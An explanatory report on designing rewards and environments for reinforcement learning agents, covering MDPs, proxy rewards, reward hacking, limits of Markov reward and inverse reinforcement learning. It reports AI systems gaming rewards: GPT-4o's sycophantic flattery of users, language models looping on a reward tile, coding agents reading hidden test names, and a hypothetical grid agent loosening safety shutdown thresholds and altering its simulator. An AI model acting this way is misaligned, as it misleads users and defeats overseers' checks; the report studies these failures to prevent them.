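# Designing agents to learn and pursue human values through rewards and environments

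## Agents, rewards and environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. They do not have to tell the agent how to do the task, but they must supply the reward and a real or simulated environment in which to earn it. The agent tends to learn whatever behaviour earns the most reward in that environment, which may not be what people wanted.

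*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) traces the question of how to get machines to do what people intend from Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s, through informal remarks by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960, to a first formal treatment by Daniel Dewey in 2011. Most work since then has used the same mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings.

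### A robot in a four-state room

That model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives a standard account. A small cleaning robot is enough to illustrate all the parts of an MDP.

The robot's room has four states: the door (where the robot starts), a rug, a patch of wet tiles, and a dirty corner. States have to be "Markov", meaning that each contains everything about the past that still matters for the future. At the door the robot has three actions: stay, head for the rug, or head for the tiles. From the rug or the tiles it can only drive on towards the corner. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. From the rug, the robot always reaches the corner. From the tiles, each try succeeds with probability 1/4; otherwise the wheels slip and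 the robot stays where it was. At the corner it cleans up and the episode ends. The designer's reward function gives a reward of 10 for reaching the corner and 0 for everything else.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. Two policies matter here: go over the rug, or go over the tiles. To compare them one needs the discounted return, which adds up the rewards but counts later ones for less:

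G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The rug policy earns 0 on the first step and 10 on the second, so with γ = 0.8 its return is 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The return of the tiles policy depends on luck, so the comparison has to use its average. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. On each try from the tiles, the robot gets a reward of 10 with probability 1/4. With probability 3/4 it is still on the tiles one step later, where its expected return is the same but discounted by one step. The value v of standing on the tiles therefore satisfies v = 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 0.8 × v, which gives v = 6.25. The door is one step earlier, so the tiles policy has a value of 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 from the start. Equations that relate the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it in this way are called Bellman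 equations, and many learning algorithms work by solving them approximately. "Value" here means expected reward and has no ethical content.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy's regret as the best policy's expected return minus that policy's own expected return. The rug policy has regret 0 and the tiles policy has regret 3.

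### Changing the reward, changing the room

In the textbook formulation, the environment produces both the reward and the next state, and a single function describes both. Researchers who study human values in agents usually separate the reward from the environment. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats the environment as an MDP with the reward function left unspecified, so that different reward functions can be compared in the same environment. Given a policy, the environment determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The reward function assigns a reward to each visit. The policy's value is the sum of the discounted visits multiplied by their rewards, so a designer can change which policy is best by changing either the environment or the reward function.

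Suppose a vase stands on the rug, the robot knocks it over whenever it crosses the rug, and the household counts the damage as −7. If the designer adds that term to the reward function, the rug policy has a value of −7 + 8 = 1. The designer could instead leave the reward function unchanged and put a gate in front of the rug, so that a robot heading for it stays at the door. The rug policy then receives no reward.

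| Policy | Designer's reward | Reward that counts the vase | Designer's reward, rug gated off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over the rug | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Over the tiles | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Either change makes the tiles the best route. Drying the tiles would be a weaker fix because both routes would then earn 8 under the designer's reward, so the robot might still cross the rug.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

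The designer's function in this example is a proxy reward, and the function that counts the vase is the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the general problem in the same way: a reward function represents the designer's preferences, but these are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. The robot's preferred policy has a regret of 4 under the true reward.

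Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy in ways that do badly on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders, as with the rug and the tiles. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares the agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic problem. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The new household robot is therefore hacking if the old one went over the tiles (a true reward of 1 against 5), but not if the old one also went through the vase. This definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy visits, but the two can still differ elsewhere. The robot's two reward functions agree perfectly along the tiles route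 and differ only on the rug, where the old robot never went.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after which the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains such models by rating their responses with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI judged that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

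Before release, the model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. User trials of this kind rely partly on the same thumbs-up clicks that had gone into the reward, so the trial probably shared the reward's flaw and was less likely to reveal it.

OpenAI had changed several things at once and described its diagnosis as early, so the case does not isolate the cause. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) isolated it in a toy setting. In its Boat Race, a language model moves around a small track and earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score tracks progress around the circuit. Before training, the models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) scored near the minimum on both. After reinforcement learning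 on the observed reward, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stepped on and off a single arrow tile. Their observed reward rose to about 22 and their hidden score ended near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model without this training, completed proper laps and got 24 observed and 48 hidden. As with the dried tiles, the two behaviors earned almost the same observed reward, and training settled on the one that was easier to find.

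Stronger optimisers can make reward misspecification worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments and trained agents of increasing size on them. As size increased, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly at some size. In one case, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true reward concerns commute time, but the proxy uses average speed instead. Small networks merge, but larger ones stop the car on the ramp. This leaves its passengers waiting but raises the average speed, because the more numerous cars on the main road never have to slow down.

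Newer evidence points partly the other way. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much better coding agents do on visible tests than on hidden ones, and finds that this gap shrinks as models get more capable, though it persists even in the strongest models. The two results seem compatible to the extent that the proxies differ. Stopping on the ramp earns strictly more proxy reward than merging, so greater ability helps an agent find that shortcut. In SpecBench, nearly every model comes close to a full score on the visible tests, and a stronger model can get there by writing a program that works. On this reading, greater ability helps when doing the task properly earns as much proxy reward as the shortcut and hurts when the shortcut earns more, though neither study tested this directly.

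### Specifying, inferring and shaping

One response is to specify the reward better. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises rewarding what one wants achieved and never a guess at how to achieve it. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. This advice is hard to follow for open-ended tasks because the score must combine many qualities into one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a flawed scorer may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark.

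Another response is to infer the reward from people. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, fits a reward function to a user's feedback and then trains the agent on it. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. It assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. The thumbs-up signal in ChatGPT was also feedback from people. An inferred reward function is still a proxy, but its errors come from the data instead of from how a designer specified it.

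Designers can also leave the reward function as it is and change the environment, as with the gate in front of the rug. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then lead to the same moves, and training can produce either goal. If an adversary picks the mazes where the mouse has the most regret, meaning it falls furthest short of the best possible reward, it will move the cheese away from the corner until only a mouse with the intended goal does well. The method needs a reward signal that stays reliable in those unusual mazes. In large-scale training, much of the work on environments is fixing their flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a system of AI agents, reports 305 fixes that its developers merged across 114 environment repositories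 during one run. One coding environment had included the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another had the correct solution in the project's version history, where an agent could look it up.

### When the objective stays uncertain

Even if developers combine these methods, some doubt about the right objective will remain. A designer cannot list everything the agent should avoid damaging, a person's behaviour usually fits more than one reward function, and engineers fix only the flaws they find. The agent, or whoever builds it, therefore has to act without knowing which of several candidate objectives is correct.

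If the designer of the cleaning robot thinks there is a vase on the rug with probability q, the rug policy earns 8 − 7q on average, which beats the 5 from the tiles whenever q is below 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that maximises the average will therefore cross the rug at a 40% risk of breaking the vase. A pessimistic agent, which judges each policy by its worst plausible result, compares 1 for the rug with 5 for the tiles and takes the tiles.

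*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a reason to lean towards pessimism. It derives a bound on the regret of optimising any proxy objective. The bound implies that underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option keeps a fair score, but a single large overestimate can do a lot, because an optimiser will pick the overestimated option. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) act on this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by training against the worst reward function that still has a given correlation with the proxy.

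But caution lowers the robot's reward by 3 if the rug was empty, and it can keep the robot from doing the task at all. If we add one more candidate, under which leaving the door at all does damage worth 9, the worst cases become −1 for the rug and −4 for the tiles, and the pessimistic robot never leaves the door. Whether pessimism is usable therefore depends on which candidates are in the set.

### Values as a reward function

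This report has so far treated human values as a reward function that exists but that nobody has managed to write down. This view rests on the reward hypothesis, which holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of rewards received over time, where each reward is a single number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* acknowledges that this may look limiting but says it has proved flexible in practice.

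Representing human values as a reward function means assuming that everything people care about trades off on one scale, so that an intact vase worth 7 units can be weighed against a clean corner worth 10. It also means assuming that good and bad moments add up, usually with later ones discounted, and that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. The worth of an action must depend only on the action and the present state, so a promise made last week can matter only if the state includes it. The true reward must also reflect somebody's values. Leike and colleagues consider only one agent and one user, and set aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them. Inferring the reward function from behaviour requires a further assumption about how people's choices, including their mistakes, relate to what they value.

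## What a reward function can express and what an error in it costs

Some goals have no reward function of the usual kind, which is a problem for Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising expected total reward. Even when a goal does have such a function, one that is nearly right can still lead to very bad behaviour, so a designer can't assume that getting close to the ideal is enough.

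### Tasks that no reward function captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. The function must be Markov, so history before the current step cannot affect the reward. Alice can state her task in three ways:

- She can list a set of acceptable policies. The reward function must then give all of them the same value from the start state, and every other policy a lower one.
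- She can order policies, with some great, some good and some to avoid, and leave other pairs unranked.
- She can order trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This suits a task like "reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty".

For each of these, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward function. A household version of one of their examples has only two states. A robot cleans a kitchen and a hall. In each room it vacuums or mops, and either way it then moves to the other room. The household wants a different tool used in each room but doesn't mind which goes where.

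The choice of tool never affects where the robot goes next, so a policy's value is a kitchen part plus a hall part. Kv and Km are the kitchen part when the robot vacuums or mops there, and Hv and Hm are the same for the hall. The two acceptable policies are worth Kv + Hm and Km + Hv, and the two unacceptable ones are worth Kv + Hv and Km + Hm. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both beat the unacceptable ones. If Alice makes both acceptable policies optimal, she makes all four optimal.

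Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward function exists. Once Alice has computed how often each policy visits each state and action, she can write each requirement that one policy beat another as a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The test compares the acceptable policies with their neighbours, which differ from an acceptable policy in exactly one action. A linear program then finds the rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and maximize the margin by which they beat the neighbours. If that margin is above zero, these rewards are a suitable reward function, and otherwise none exists. In the example of the two tools, adding the inequalities shows that the margin is at most zero, so no suitable reward function exists.

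"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" applies this test to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even if no single function works in all of them. The designer therefore needs to know where the agent will work to be sure that a reward function conveys the task.

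### What the reward hypothesis assumes

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences instead of policies. These preferences are over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and gambles over histories. The paper proves that a Markov reward function can represent such preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it excludes |
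| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is at least as good as the other | Having no view at all, as when someone cannot compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of C into both A and B does not change which is better | Limits on an overall probability or average |
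| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priorities, where no benefit justifies even a tiny risk |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Preferences about the future that the past can reverse |

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They already guarantee a number u for the worth of each whole history. One could define the reward for each step as the change in u, but computing it might take a perfect memory of everything that came before. The fifth axiom removes that need. With it, the worth of a step followed by a history h is

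u(step, h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

where r is the reward and γ the discount, which may vary from step to step.

The preferences of the household with two tools violate the fifth axiom. After the robot vacuums the kitchen, the household prefers that it mop the hall, but after it mops the kitchen, the household prefers that it vacuum the hall. Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state can fix cases like this. If the state records the last tool used, the designer can reward the robot for switching tools.

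More memory does not help with a violation of independence. Suppose a household wants as much cleaning as possible, provided that the chance of a broken vase is at most 50%. It prefers a safe route with a cleaning reward of 5 to a reckless route with a reward of 10 that always breaks the vase. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the robot takes its route or stays at the door for no reward. The reckless plan now meets the limit and earns 5 on average, while the safe plan earns 2.5, so the household's preference reverses. Recording more history in the state cannot capture the limit, because the limit applies to the probability of breaking the vase, and a single history shows only whether the vase broke.

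People's actual choices often violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from behaving consistently in pursuit of it. Their reply defends the theorem but leaves open whether people's considered values satisfy the axioms.

### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

A designer who wants only one particular deterministic policy can always make it optimal, for instance by rewarding the agent for each action that the policy would take. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also want the reward function to rank all other policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one.

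They prove that, by this standard, a single Markov reward function can stand in for several only if a weighted sum of them gives the right ranking. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of a group. A single reward function therefore cannot express giving one reward function strict priority over another, maximising one while keeping another above a minimum, or counting how many targets a policy meets. It also cannot express maximising the lowest of several scores, unless one reward function always gives the lowest score.

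A pessimistic agent maximises the lowest score its candidate objectives give, so in general no ordinary reward function can reproduce pessimism. The cleaning robot that suspects a vase on the rug is an exception. The reward that counts the vase is never higher than the designer's, so the robot could maximise that reward alone.

Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. Someone might prefer a policy that always returns 5 to one that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by making each extra unit of return count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot express such a rescaling of the total return. An example from Bowling and colleagues helps explain why. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so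 the best action depends on the past.

The last group of tasks, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what the agent could have done. For example, the agent may be required to always be able to get back to where it started. Markov rewards typically cannot express these tasks either, because the return adds up rewards only for what happened, and this requirement also depends on routes the agent never took.

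Strict priorities and limits on probabilities are probably the most important parts of human values that a reward function can't express. A right that no amount of convenience can outweigh is a strict priority. A designer can approximate it with a very large penalty, but the agent will still accept a small enough chance of violating the right in exchange for some other reward.

### Leaving something out

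Even when a suitable reward function exists, the designer may not write all of it down. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines proxy rewards that leave out some of what people care about. In the paper's model, the true reward rises with each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The designer gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy reward.

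One example is a system that recommends content. The true reward is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8, and that no attribute can fall below zero. If the system shifts resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, the true reward first rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when the two attributes in the proxy reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero.

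Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in some cases the loss has no such limit. Optimising a proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push the true reward below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. How alarming the theorem is depends largely on the second condition, because an attribute that soon reaches its minimum limits the damage.

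One remedy is to have the robot avoid side effects by not changing any attribute the proxy omits. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. This is difficult because the robot must protect a large set of things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each point the designer includes the attributes that yield the most true reward per unit of resources. In the example, these are ad revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, so the original proxy was right until then, and the mistake was to keep using it afterward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Without the first assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off at once. The person must also remain able to intervene and must know which attributes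 currently matter most. This is easier than writing down the whole true reward, but still demanding.

### Rewarding the means

A reward function can also go wrong by including things that people want only for the sake of something else. If someone chooses vegetables over ice cream, they may like vegetables, or they may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly infers that they like vegetables will cook more of them when it should have looked for healthier ice cream.

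Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use an environment with three states to show how much damage this confusion can do. The agent starts in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave has probability ε of taking it to the means state, which has reward −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal state, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

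With ε = 0.1 and M = 100, a full circuit takes on average ten steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. The agent earns −1 + 100 = 99 over these 12 steps, or 8.25 per step, which matches the general formula ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

The value of a state here is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, above the average of 8.25 per step. The goal gives a reward of 100 and leads to the common state one step later, so its value is 100 − 8.25 = 91.75 higher than the common state's. The means gives a reward of −1 and leads to the goal one step later, so its value is 1 + 8.25 = 9.25 lower than the goal's, and therefore 82.5 higher than the common state's.

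Suppose the agent learns its reward function from a person's choices between single steps, and the person sensibly considers where each step leads. A common method of reward learning assumes that the person considers only the reward within each step, so it treats value as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned reward function equals the value function up to a constant.

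| State | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 82.5 |
| Goal | 100 | 91.75 |

Staying at the means earns a learned reward of 82.5 per step, while the full circuit averages (82.5 + 91.75)/12, or about 14.5. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

With these numbers, the agent gets stuck even if its reward function is 88% true reward and only 12% value. Marklund and colleagues prove that any share of value, however small, gets the agent stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

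The theorem covers only this small environment, but the paper identifies two features likely to cause trouble elsewhere. The agent cannot visit the highly rewarding states often, and it can easily linger in a state that is promising but unrewarding in itself. The paper cites an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function gave credit for progress, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. An AI therapist could fail in the same way, by repeatedly getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute without ever curing them.

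### How much a designer would have to convey

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* measures the problem in bits of information. The reward functions it considers depend only on outcomes, meaning whole courses of events, not on the actions that lead to them. It assumes the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The paper defines a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot whose policy is an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function rearranges the world for arbitrary ends, which is probably disastrous. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below some threshold V between the two robots' performance levels.

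Under certain assumptions, a proxy that avoids catastrophe must carry at least this much information about the true reward function:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v)

Here p is the probability that a capable agent brings about a given outcome when it tries, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where this average is highest. v is the true reward from maximising the best unrelated reward function, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)), which grows as v approaches zero. D is roughly the number of bits needed to point out one safe outcome. That outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer has to point out about 1/p of them.

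The paper illustrates this with a coding agent that runs an energy grid. If its reward depends on outage counts and simulated tests, the agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and then alter the simulator. A designer can patch any one of these loopholes but cannot list them all. Describing a single outcome, including all future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

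The formula gives terabytes for each outcome only if v is astronomically close to zero. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into clusters with the same reward. The paper argues that the bound may stay just as large, because a cluster may be no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. That argument seems doubtful for a broad cluster such as "the grid stays up", which a competent agent could bring about in most environments even if it could not produce a given sequence of logs exactly.

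A third theorem shows that, however little information the proxy carries, the agent can still do better than the harmless, uninformed policy, given the right proxy and the right limit on optimisation. The limit penalises the agent for moving away from uninformed policies. The theorem does not specify how strong the penalty should be.

### How near is near enough

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether it is enough for a proxy to be close to the true reward. They assume that developers can guarantee the two agree on all but a small fraction of states, and that the agent then optimises the proxy without limit. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it drives the true reward to its minimum, whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

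In one example, an agent sets two railway switches. The four possible settings have true rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. A proxy that matches the first three rewards but gives the crash a 1 is correct for 75% of the states, yet it leads the agent to choose the crash. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and no state has a true reward of 1, an error in a single state is enough to cause a catastrophe. If some states do have a true reward of 1, and the true rewards take at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of those states and one more. With a continuous range of states, anything less than perfect agreement leaves catastrophe possible, because a proxy can match the true reward almost everywhere and have a narrow spike at the worst state.

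This seems much bleaker than the result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where an incomplete proxy was useful for a while. The difference is partly in what the theorems claim. Cross and colleagues prove only that a catastrophic proxy could pass the developers' check, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the spike unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict check to be well aligned. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes the stronger claim that any proxy with too little information does badly on average, but it has to assume unrelated rewards. The key question is therefore how errors in learned reward functions are distributed, and none of these theorems answers it.

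The three-state example suggests that some damaging errors arise naturally from people's ordinary foresight, without anyone putting a spike in the reward function. But the damage also depends on an environment where the agent can stay at the means. If the agent had to move on after one step there, it could choose only the circuit or the common state, and even the learned reward would favour the circuit.

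Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that includes every attribute people care about but trades them off at the wrong rates. An agent that optimizes this proxy at least ends up on the frontier where it cannot improve one attribute without giving up another. The possible loss then depends on how bad the worst point on that frontier is, and people could still hate that compromise. For example, a restaurant agent rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely.

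The seriousness of an error in a reward function also depends on what counts as a bad result. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) criticise the usual measures. Regret measures the distance from the best possible result, so it cannot distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one. The worst possible result is what an agent would produce if it set out to do harm, while most concern about misalignment involves harm as a by-product. They also criticise Cross and colleagues for defining partial catastrophe by a fixed level of true reward, with no reference point.

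They propose two reference points of their own. The baseline value B is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value O is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. In the game Minecraft, B might come from a city that a player has spent years building, and O from a world of random blocks. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if it is at most

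ηO + (1 − η)B

In a small grid world where human activity tends to improve the state, the authors calculate that B is about 7.8 and O is 0. An agent that scores 3.9 has left people with half of what they had.

This definition replaces the one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an earlier paper by the same three authors. They now object that the old definition relied on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which depends on non-obvious facts about the environment. The new paper defines catastrophe but has no theorem about which reward errors lead to it.

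How bad an agent's behaviour looks can depend on what it is compared with. In the three-state example, the stuck agent has a regret of 9.25 per step relative to the best policy. If the world would have stayed in the common state without the agent, deploying it made people worse off by only 1 per step.

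## When a reward function can be learned and how the choice of environment helps

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, so people don't have to write down what they value. Suppose for now that the person acts optimally, or nearly so. Real people often don't, and a wrong model of how they choose can lead to a wrong reward function. But even with this assumption and unlimited data, a person's behaviour in one environment fits many reward functions. Some of these differ only in ways that never affect behaviour, but others would make an agent act quite differently if its environment changed. A reward function is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would single it out, ignoring differences that never affect behaviour.

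### What optimal behaviour reveals

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an exact test of whether a reward function fits an observed policy π. Let R list the reward of each state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities when the person follows π, and P_a the same table when they always take action a. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

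where I is the identity matrix and γ the discount factor. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value function of π. The inequality therefore means that, from every state, the person's own action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that action a leads to.

Suppose a person has a kitchen and a study and decides each hour whether to stay or change rooms. They always go to the study and stay there. With these two states, the inequality reduces to R(study) ≥ R(kitchen). The rewards for the study and the kitchen could be 1 and 0, 100 and −5, or 0 and 0. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything the person might do.

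*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds. One kind, representational unidentifiability, concerns only how a reward function is written down. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1, so that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They also include the constant reward in this kind, because no experiment can rule it out.

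Experimental unidentifiability, the more serious kind, occurs when reward functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere can't be told apart in one environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a square y on the way may also have a smaller reward. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. Suppose the agent settles at y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. If no other square has a reward, the reward at y must be at least γ⁷ times the reward at x, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.8, that is about 21%.

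### Building environments, or choosing from a list

Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities and see what the agent would do in every state. The experimenter starts by finding the best state through a knockout tournament. In each pair of states, the agent can stay where it is or switch to the other, and its choice shows which of the two is better. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state.

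The experimenter then places every other state on the scale between these two. Suppose the study is best, the kitchen is worst, and the person also has a garden. In the next environment, a person in the garden can either stay there forever or take a gamble that puts them permanently in the kitchen with probability α and in the study otherwise. If they are indifferent at α = 0.3, the garden has a reward of 0.7. The experimenter finds the point of indifference for all the states at the same time by halving the range of α after each answer.

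The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the largest error allowed. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The procedure relies on the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which guarantees that a point of indifference exists.

Few experimenters can redesign the environment this freely. For those limited to a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy method. It tracks the set of reward functions that fit all observations so far. For each environment on the list, it calculates how much of this set the least informative observation would eliminate, then picks the environment where that amount is largest. The method relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment can never rule out more after other experiments than it could have before them. Amin and Singh prove that if the best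 strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with n experiments, the greedy method comes within ε of that reduction using n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the set's initial volume.

They tested the method on 10 × 10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They measured the error in the worst-estimated square. With a single maze, this error was above 5 even for the best pairing of one of 100 random mazes with one of ten settings of the inference method. After 25 mazes, the greedy method had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. Missing one of the smaller rewards completely would give an error of 1, so the random methods apparently often failed to estimate these rewards accurately.

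### The rewards that fit a noisy person

A perfectly optimal person reveals only which option is better. Someone who makes mistakes reveals more, provided that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a person who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices, where entropy measures how random the choices are. Let V(s) be the value of state s to this person, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a there:

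Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and E stands for the average over possible next states. The person's best policy then chooses each action with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Enough observation determines π and the transition probabilities, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v, there is exactly one reward function for which π is the best policy and v is the value function. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free parameters, one per state.

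For example, suppose that in both the kitchen and the study, the person stays half the time and leaves half the time. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and let the reward depend on the action as well as the room. Both of the following reward functions fit this behaviour.

| Reward function | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen | Stay in study | Leave study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
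| Kitchen lover | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

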